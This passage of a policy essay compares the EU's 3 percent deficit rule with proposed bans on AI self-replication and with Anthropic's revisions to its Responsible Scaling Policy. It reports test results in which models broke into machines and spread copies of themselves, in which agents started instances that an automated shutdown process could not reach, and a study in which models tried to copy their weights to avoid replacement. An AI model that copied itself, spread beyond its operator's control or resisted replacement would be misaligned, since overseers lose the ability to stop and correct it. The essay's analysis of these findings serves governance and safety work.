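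European governments adopted the 3 percent figure in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which prepared the way for the euro. They feared that a country sharing the currency might borrow recklessly and leave the others to rescue it. By then there was a justification for the number. The treaty also limited total government debt to 60 percent of GDP, which was about the European average. If an economy grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation, a government with debt of 60 percent of GDP can borrow another 3 percent each year without raising the ratio, because 5 percent of 60 is 3. But at 3 percent growth, the debt of a government that always borrowed 3 percent of GDP would settle at 100 percent.

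The treaty never made the limit absolute. A deficit above 3 percent can be excused if the excess is "exceptional and temporary" and the deficit stays close to the limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews the case and makes recommendations, but the Council, made up of the member states' finance ministers, decides. If the Council finds a deficit excessive, it sets a deadline for the country to correct it. A euro country that fails to act can eventually be fined. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had demanded, added detailed rules and was supposed to make the penalties credible.

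At first the limit worked rather well, because countries had to meet it to join the euro. Italy cut its deficit from about 7 percent of GDP in 1996 to under 3 percent in 1997, partly with a special "tax for Europe." Some of the effort went into accounting. France got down to 3 percent in 1997 with the help of a payment of 37.5 billion francs from France Télécom, which reduced that year's deficit but required the state to take on the company's future pension bills.

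### Exceptions from 2003 to 2025

Once a country had joined the euro, the other members could no longer threaten to keep it out. Portugal was the first euro member to face the excessive deficit procedure, in 2002, and it cut spending. France and Germany also exceeded 3 percent that year and again in 2003. In November 2003 the Commission asked the finance ministers to move both countries to the last stage before penalties. Ministers could not vote on such a measure against their own country, but France and Germany could vote on each other's cases. The proposals failed to get the necessary majority, and the ministers put both procedures on hold over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The European Court of Justice annulled that decision in July 2004 because the ministers had departed from the treaty's procedure. But it did not order them to adopt the Commission's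 proposals, and neither country paid a fine.

The governments then reformed the pact in 2005. Previously, a recession generally excused a deficit only if the economy had shrunk by at least 2 percent in a year, though a country could plead its case after a smaller fall. The reform accepted any year of negative growth, or a long period of very slow growth. It also required the Commission to consider "other relevant factors," including spending on research and on "the unification of Europe," which suited Germany because it was still paying for reunification. The limit remained at 3 percent, but governments had many more grounds for arguing that a larger deficit should be excused.

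The 2008 financial crisis pushed most of Europe over the limit, and by 2011 the Council had open procedures against 24 of the 27 member states. The crisis also exposed problems in measuring deficits. Greece had forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent for 2009, and the final figure was more than 15 percent. In response, the EU tried to take discretion away from the ministers. Since 2011, a fine the Commission recommends against a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes to stop it.

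That reform was tested in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Spain could have been fined about €2 billion. But the new rules let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, and it recommended none for either country, citing the difficult economy and the reforms both had already made. The ministers agreed in August. The Commission had also been lenient with France, whose deadline for getting below 3 percent had moved from 2012 to 2013, then to 2015 and then to 2017. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told an interviewer that France got such treatment "because it is France."

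In March 2020, as governments closed their economies to slow the spread of COVID-19, the EU activated the general escape clause in its fiscal rules for the first time. Nearly every member state ran a deficit above 3 percent that year. Few economists would have wanted governments to cut spending during the pandemic, and the rules allowed the clause to be used. However, it stayed in force until the end of 2023, well after the worst of the emergency.

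A 2024 reform kept the 3 percent figure but based the rest of the system on spending plans that each government negotiates with the Commission. The plans last four years, or up to seven if the government promises reforms and investment. The reform also reduced fines to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, in the hope that the EU would be more willing to impose them. In July 2024 the Council opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, and kept an older one open against Romania. It opened another against Austria in 2025.

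By then governments wanted to rearm against Russia. In 2025 the Commission invited them to claim a national escape clause for defense, which lets a country exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for four years. A government already at 3 percent could run a deficit of about 4.5 percent without penalty for the difference. The Council approved the clause for 15 countries in July 2025 and for Germany in October.

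Germany's Ifo Institute reported in 2016 that member states had exceeded the 3 percent limit 165 times. The rules excused 51 of these breaches because of recessions. France had 11 of the remaining 114, more than any other country. Breaches have continued, and in 2024 twelve of the 27 states had deficits of 3 percent or more. The EU has fined Spain €19 million and Austria €27 million for misreporting their figures, but it has never fined a state for the size of its deficit. Hungary came closest to a penalty for its deficit in 2012, when the Council voted to withhold €495 million of development funds. Hungary then cut its deficit, and the Council lifted the suspension before it took effect.

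### A broken limit that still changed behavior

*Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), by the International Monetary Fund economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, compares the deficits that EU countries reported with an estimate of how those deficits would have been distributed without the rule. The limit drew deficits toward 3 percent. More fell close to that level than the estimate predicted, and fewer were very large.

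A line that governments often break can therefore still restrain them. A finance minister facing a deficit of 6 percent may never get it below 3, but colleagues, voters and lenders can use the limit to judge how much further the deficit has to fall. The limit can serve as a focal point even when nobody expects punishment for exceeding it.

Caselli and Wingender also found that the limit reduced the number of large surpluses. Governments that might have saved more in good years seem to have treated a 3 percent deficit as acceptable. That left them less room under the limit in a recession, when breaches are hardest to avoid. A ceiling on AI autonomy could have a similar effect if companies that would otherwise have stopped well short of it came to regard everything below it as approved.

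Some of the clustering may reflect accounting adjustments rather than lower borrowing. *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) found that after the pact took effect, governments used such adjustments to keep borrowing out of the official deficit. Their debts grew by more than the reported deficits could explain. Caselli and Wingender's result therefore shows that the limit changed what governments reported. It probably also changed what they spent, though perhaps by less.

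### Why one limit held better

The most obvious difference is that the deficit limit is harder to obey. A laboratory that could keep an embryo alive for a week lost nothing by promising to stop after two. A government with a deficit of 5 percent has to raise taxes or cut spending, often during a recession and sometimes just before an election. Recessions, a pandemic and a war also gave governments good reasons for an exception, and each exception made the next one easier to request. Embryo researchers are only now beginning to make a comparable case, on behalf of women who have had repeated miscarriages.

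Unlike the 14-day rule, the deficit limit is also enforced by the governments it binds. In Britain, HFEA inspectors examine a laboratory's records, and prosecutors and courts can deal with a crime, but none of them runs an embryo laboratory. In the EU, the finance ministers who decide whether a deficit is excessive have their own budgets to defend, and they need one another's votes on many other matters. In 2003, two of the largest states in the Council were both in breach. A minister who voted to punish them could expect little sympathy if his own country later breached the limit.

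Researchers gave up little by following the embryo rule, and it also had independent judges, so comparing it with the deficit limit cannot show which mattered more. Two episodes offer a little evidence. The American team that stopped in 2016 faced no inspector or court, so having little to lose and concern for the field's reputation seem to have been enough for a while. The 2011 reform changed the voting rule to make it harder for ministers to block a fine. This did not help with the first fines under the new system, which the Commission recommended cancelling because the officials who had to start the process also thought a fine would do more harm than good.

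Italy, however, made painful cuts to meet the limit before joining the euro, because missing it could have meant exclusion. It did so even though several of the government leaders who would decide on its membership led countries that were also candidates. Refusing a country admission seems to be easier than taking money from it once it has joined. The embryo regulator always has this advantage, because a laboratory needs a license to work at all.

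An AI limit enforced by licenses would be closer to the British arrangement. If AI companies or governments instead voted on one another's breaches, they would be in much the same position as the finance ministers in 2003, and the largest developers would probably be the hardest to punish.

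## The proposed ban on AI copying itself without human approval

A ban on AI copying itself without human approval is appealing partly because inspectors could, in principle, count the copies, just as they can count days to enforce the 14-day rule. Researchers call this copying self-replication, which means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Several groups have proposed similarly worded bans, but some would forbid building a system that could copy itself, while others would forbid only the copying. Some systems can already copy themselves, though whether any has done so without approval depends on what counts as approval.

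### Why scientists singled out copying

An AI model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model. While it runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can watch what it does and switch it off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that neither safeguard works once a system can reliably spread to machines elsewhere. It also expects a kind of natural selection, in which copies that hide better or earn more money for computing would outlast the rest. The surviving copies could therefore become harder to remove even if nobody designed them that way.

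Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that people trying to stop a self-replicating AI system would have to disable every copy. This makes copying different from most other extensions of AI autonomy. A company that has given an AI system too much control over its payments can take that control back if it can still stop the system. A ban on self-replication protects the ability to stop a system as a last resort, and therefore the chance to undo other mistakes.

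The ban covers even copying that would not by itself put a system beyond control. A system that had copied itself once would still need computers, money and a way to avoid the people looking for it.

### Four versions of the ban

The best-known version of the ban comes from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

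Under this wording, a system breaks the rule if it is able to copy itself without human approval and assistance, even if it never does. A system that needed only a click on "yes" and then did everything else itself would also break the rule, because the statement requires assistance as well as approval. The ban extends to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not get around it by having a system build a slightly different successor. The scientists' line on seeking power, by contrast, forbids systems from taking actions to gain undue power but doesn't mention whether they are able to.

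Russell and other members of a World Economic Forum council later listed possible limits in *AI red lines*. One is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves." This wording makes no explicit exception for copying that humans approve, although the introduction refers to "unauthorized" self-replication. The council members stress that they are not recommending every item on their list as law.

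An explainer on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes the forbidden act as an AI system "copying or improving itself without human approval." The explainer, which gives its writers' views and not the OECD's, argues that copying is easier to define than seeking power because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But it also calls for systems built never to cross such a line, even on explicit instructions. If a person tells a system to copy itself, it is unclear whether the instruction counts as approval or as an order the system should refuse.

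One example given by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, is again based on what a system is able to do. It would ban developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization." The campaign does not endorse any particular line.

### Able to copy, told to copy and copying unprompted

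Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to replicate from its propensity, meaning whether it seeks to replicate at all. A system that can copy itself might do so when somebody tells it to, or when nobody has mentioned copying. Similarly, a locksmith can open a stranger's front door, which is legal if the owner asks and a crime if nobody did.

Whether an AI system can copy itself, whether it will when told to, and whether it would if left alone are separate questions, and evidence on one often reveals little about the others. If researchers tell a system to copy itself and it succeeds, they learn that it is able and willing to follow the instruction, but not what it would do if left alone. A system that refuses may still be able to copy itself, and one that tries and fails might succeed with better tools.

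Taken literally, a ban on copying "without human approval" would permit an AI system to spread across other people's computers on a criminal's orders, because the criminal is a human who has approved the copying. To forbid this, the rule would have to require approval from somebody with authority over both the system and the machines it is copying itself to. None of the four versions specifies that.

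### What the tests have found

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the line. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), tested two models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 9 of 10. Neither model ever refused. OpenAI and Google had reported that their stronger models could complete few of the steps. The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), recorded successes in models with as few as 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

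The researchers had told each system to replicate itself and given it access to the machine on which the copy would run. The trials therefore showed nothing about unprompted copying, and little about whether a system could spread to other people's computers. Pan and colleagues also described a system that copied itself to avoid being shut down, but they had added code instructing it to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived.

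The technology site BGR objected that the models succeeded only because the researchers gave them extra tools for operating the computer. This is a weaker objection, since companies now routinely give such tools to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software). The access the researchers provided matters more, because a system trying to escape its developer would usually have to find a machine and get into it first.

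RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues (2025), covers more of the obstacles but tests them separately. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fairly well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan work as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Models' success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests reportedly rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, with no model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

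Newer results have settled much of the disagreement about whether AI models can copy themselves. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade reported that several models had broken into another computer and set up a working AI system there without human help along the way.

| Model | Runs in which it refused | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
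| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, which makes sense for measuring ability. A measure of whether a model will replicate when told to should count refusals as failures to replicate, and by that measure GPT-5.4 looks much safer. But refusals offer little protection with a model like Qwen, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing.

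Claude and GPT installed a copy of a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers. The Qwen models copied themselves. In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread from a computer in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

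All the target computers had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look far less alarming on a business network with even moderate monitoring. He may be right about the models in that study, though models have become more capable since. Even if he is right, his objection doesn't show that the models stayed within the bans on ability, because neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call's example makes an exception for systems that can copy themselves only onto poorly defended machines.

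In October 2026, Anthropic published a further warning, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If these small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026. Soon afterward, they might be able to spread across cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. The number of copies might take days to double, but there would be no central point from which to shut them off.

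Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Critics also object that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model controlling them ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The dispute is partly about what has to be copied for it to count as self-replication. If someone switches off the controlling model, a device with its own weights is still dangerous, unlike one that only takes orders from that model.

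Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, signed the Global Call. It has not broken a promise, because the campaign endorses no specific line. Signing commits a company to little while the wording remains open. A ban on the ability to self-copy would also now come too late to prevent the first violation, because developers have already released the weights of several capable models and nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Anthropic seems to expect replicators to persist too, advising people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay," as ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports.

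### How replication lost its place in company policies

When the Fudan researchers published their first results, they pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated self-replication as one of the gravest risks in their safety policies. These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that are supposed to trigger a stated response, such as stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues trace how two of the companies have since reduced the role of replication in their policies.

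| Policy | How it treated replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | The ability would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards |
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) | Replication with minimal human instruction counted as a "critical" risk |
| Anthropic's version 2.0 (2024) | A "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 |
| OpenAI's version 2 (2025) | A topic for research, which no longer affected whether OpenAI could release a model |
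| Anthropic's version 3.0 (2026) | No longer among the thresholds for ASL-3 |

Anthropic explained in 2024 that reaching the checkpoint would lead it to test more and prepare safeguards faster, but would not automatically trigger those safeguards. It was more concerned that AI systems might greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI reserves its tracked category for risks that meet several criteria, including that the danger is plausible and that the company can measure it, and it judged that replication did not yet meet all of them. Both explanations seem reasonable, since an AI that can copy itself may still be unable to survive people's attempts to remove it, and a company might sensibly save its strictest measures for an AI that can.

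Critics see a retreat, and the website Live in the Future argues that the companies lowered their guardrails in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise in ability. The timing only partly fits. Anthropic downgraded replication in 2024 and OpenAI in the spring of 2025, but even the Claude model released that May succeeded in only 6 percent of Palisade's runs, so the companies may have judged correctly at the time that the danger was still some way off. Anthropic's removal of replication from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because Claude's success rate reached 81 percent that same year. The removal may have mattered little in practice, since Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 safeguards to its strongest models because of concerns about biological weapons.

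More seriously, the companies loosened their policies before the ability arrived and did not tighten them when it did. This is repeal in the sense used earlier, since the companies published the new versions openly. But unlike the bill in Burkina Faso, these revisions to long technical documents came with no vote or deadline that gave opponents an occasion to object. The policies also had no outside defender. A company that sets a threshold and decides whether it still matters can remove the threshold just as the evidence begins to show that a model has passed it.

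### An agent that starts a second copy of itself

Suppose a delivery company lets an AI agent run its rented cloud servers. One evening an employee asks the agent to analyze a year of delivery records by morning. The agent works out that it will finish late, so it rents another server, starts a second instance of itself there and divides the work. At dawn it shuts the second instance down. The agent had permission to rent servers, but nobody had told it to copy itself or forbidden it to.

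| Version | What it forbids | Whether the second instance breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Being able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Yes. The agent could do this before that evening, and nobody assisted it |
| World Economic Forum | Copying itself autonomously | Probably, since copying was the agent's own idea |
| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | Copying itself without human approval | Only if permission to rent servers does not count as approval |
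| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Developing or deploying a system capable of copying itself without explicit authorization | Probably, but the developer and the delivery company broke the rule, not the agent |

Agents have behaved much like this in tests. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers in Shanghai examined whether agents would replicate without being asked. They gave agents ordinary jobs running online services, with instructions that did not mention copying. In an updated edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly shut parts of it down. Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 launched at least one new instance in some runs. Seven sometimes set up a separate deployment that the shutdowns did not reach. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90 percent of its runs.

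Liu and colleagues describe the separate deployments as an "escape," but they had told the agents to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and starting more instances is a standard way to do that. The results show that agents will copy themselves without being told to when copying helps with the job, but not that the agents were trying to preserve themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports similar tests of more than 20 agents, and according to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models attempted to replicate. These findings are consistent with the UK institute's report of no spontaneous attempts if "spontaneous" means copying that serves no task a person has set.

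There is stronger evidence of models trying to copy themselves against people's wishes, but not much. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. The delivery company's agent was only trying to meet a deadline.

It is also debatable whether the delivery agent copied itself at all. If it uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the second instance is just another copy of a fairly small program that sends requests to the same model. The developer can stop both instances at once by cutting off access. Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models for their experiments partly for this reason. A ban that covered only copies of the weights would not apply to the delivery agent, but it would be easy to get around. An agent could install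 a different model, as Claude did with Qwen in the Palisade tests, and give it the agent's own instructions so that it continued the work. Even the Beijing statement's clause on new systems might not apply if the substitute were weaker than the original. A rule against starting any other AI agent without approval would close this gap, but it would also prohibit an even larger number of harmless acts.

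The hardest case is automatic approval. Suppose the delivery company has a program that grants any request for a server costing less than $500, and it approved the agent's request. A manager wrote that rule a year ago, when only employees could request servers, and never thought about AI. Whether the agent acted "unsupervised" depends on which of at least three things the word means: that nobody was watching at the time, that no rule written by a person allowed the purchase, or that the company could not have shut down both machines at any moment. Only the first was true here, and the third arguably matters most.

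If an automatic yes counts as human approval, the ban would forbid almost nothing. In the Palisade experiments, a program approved every command that Claude and GPT gave, but that did not make the runs supervised. Requiring a person to approve each copy, however, could be impractical. Companies that offer AI services run many copies of a model, and ordinary software starts and stops them as demand changes. An employee who had to approve hundreds of copies a day would soon stop considering each one. As AI agents take over managing servers, it also becomes harder to tell whether the company's software started another copy or the AI copied itself.

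A named person could approve a fixed number of copies in advance, on particular machines and until a particular date. A delivery company, for example, could allow its agent up to four instances on its own account until Friday. A fifth would be a breach, and anyone with access to the account's records could count them. Like the 14-day rule on embryo research, this limit would be somewhat arbitrary but easy to check. However, a manager in a hurry could raise it to eight and later to fifty, each time for a good reason, and a bright line is meant to prevent this kind of gradual change.

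Schelling advised looking for a difference in kind. The clearest one here is between machines that the operator can switch off and machines that it cannot. A ban on copies outside the operator's control would not affect the delivery company, but it would forbid a system from spreading to computers it had broken into, even if a person had ordered it to. It would also more closely match the danger that worried the scientists in Beijing. However, copies on other people's machines are the hardest to detect. Cloud providers could help by requiring customers to register every AI agent they run and treating any unregistered agent as a breach, without working out why it was there. This would not catch copies on home devices such as television boxes, which no provider inspects.

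## AI companies' promises to stop at dangerous capabilities

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop." A company might promise that once its models can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release them until it has filters that reliably block such help. A stricter promise also covers training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company or be stolen before its release.

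These promises attracted people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Those who thought dangerous models were decades away gave up nothing by agreeing, and those who expected them within a year or two got a stopping point in writing before any company had such a model to sell. Scientists accepted the 14-day rule for embryo research under similar conditions, but a laboratory can follow that rule by counting days, while an AI company has to work out what its model can do. The company usually runs the tests and interprets the results itself, and stands to lose if they show a dangerous capability.

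### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies.

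Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the strictest levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined because it did not yet know what much more capable models would require.

Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act too, so that the threshold would in effect serve as a focal point for people outside the company. It expected to need their help because it doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone.

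The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen user requests and model responses to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require large developers to publish theirs.

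| Version | Took effect | Changes to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception, covering competitors that pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for greatly accelerating AI progress |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
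| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; the strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds, more outside review, and a statement that Anthropic is still free to pause |

Some of the early changes were minor. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that neither lapse had put anyone at risk, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. This was a sensible response to a trivial breach, but the company had still fallen short of a rule and then relaxed it.

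In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard without renaming it. Until then, it had explicitly excused ASL-3 security only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A new footnote excused it from stopping any sophisticated insider. Anthropic called the revision minor and made it in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into use.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

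Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and gave three main reasons for dropping the promise. One was a "zone of ambiguity" in which it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies end. It applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies to do the same.

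A capability threshold is not a bright line if even the company, with full access to the model, cannot tell which side of it the model is on. The students Barrett and Dannenberg studied had the same problem when they didn't know where the danger began.

Anthropic also complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Finally, it argued that no company could meet the highest standards alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

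In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may well be right, but it would apply to almost any pause that mattered. Stopping hurts a company mainly when its competitors keep going, and Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A company that had lost its willingness to stop could give the same reason as one that had learned something new, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. Elster's warning that a precommitment blocks good changes of mind along with bad ones is relevant here, although Anthropic's precommitment did not prevent it from changing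 its mind.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund describe this problem, which Anthropic had acknowledged.

Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold in the old policy took a lot of judgment. A model would cross one threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

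The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the model's system card (the safety document published with it). Eleven said the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three said it probably could, and two said it already could. Anthropic then followed up with those five. All of them had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the company counted none of the 16 as a yes. A critic pointed out that Anthropic had not followed up with the eleven who gave the more convenient answer.

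Version 3.0 then removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did not use the finding to avoid all scrutiny. But it dropped the threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It still promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It now lists stronger security, roughly at the level needed to keep state-backed thieves from stealing a model, only as a recommendation for the industry.

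Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments," and the company will grade its own progress toward them. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the dangers of its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it decided to continue. Outside experts must review a report only in certain cases. However, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request a review.

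Some commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic has committed to follow its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. According to Williams and Freund, it will also adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better than its own and can match it at similar cost.

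Under its old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if others fell short, whereas now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if others do better. The change matters when nobody is sure what other developers are doing, because the company keeps to its starting standard in the meantime. If every developer promised to follow the rest, they could all keep their promises while waiting for someone else to go first. The new promise makes going first less risky for a competitor, since Anthropic has said it would try to follow. But somebody would have to show that the competitor's safeguards were real, and companies keep many details of their security secret.

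Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) defines the remaining threshold for automated AI research more exactly. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, meaning two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, the combined improvement is ninefold. Two years' progress in one would then require an improvement of about 81 times (9 × 9), not 18 times.

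This definition is clearer than the one in version 3.0, but crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans at that level include security research, keeping and analyzing records of all its important AI development, and outside review of its Risk Report. In April, the company added a statement that it can pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, which it could already do.

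### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the original policy as binding. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it tied them to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold the company to it. Others said people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, and were shocked that it would remove the "then" from its if-then commitments.

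Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, agreed that the policy had been easy to read as a promise to pause unilaterally and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but he denied that this had been its purpose. He had hoped that voluntary policies would build agreement on when to stop, which governments would then turn into regulation. He thought a new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal, and he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He agreed with his critics, however, that "we can't leave this up to the companies."

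Karnofsky had already suggested, in a report on if-then commitments, that companies include escape clauses allowing them to stop complying if a competitor that ignored such limits was close to building more capable models. He credited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with more detailed wording for such a clause. At least one critic accepted that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent, and objected instead to what other Anthropic employees had said.

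The text of the 2023 policy supports the critics, and the text of the 2024 version supports the defenders. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition from another American company would hardly have qualified. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who read it could have known that the promise had become conditional. But Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and most people remember the main promise better than a footnote.

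Another critic thought the escape clause hardly mattered, because a company that can rewrite its promise at any time has not committed itself to anything. On Elster's account of precommitment, this is mostly right, because Anthropic gave nobody outside the company the power to hold it to the policy. Because the promise was public, breaking it lost Anthropic the trust of people whose good opinion it wanted, but the prospect of this loss did not prevent the change.

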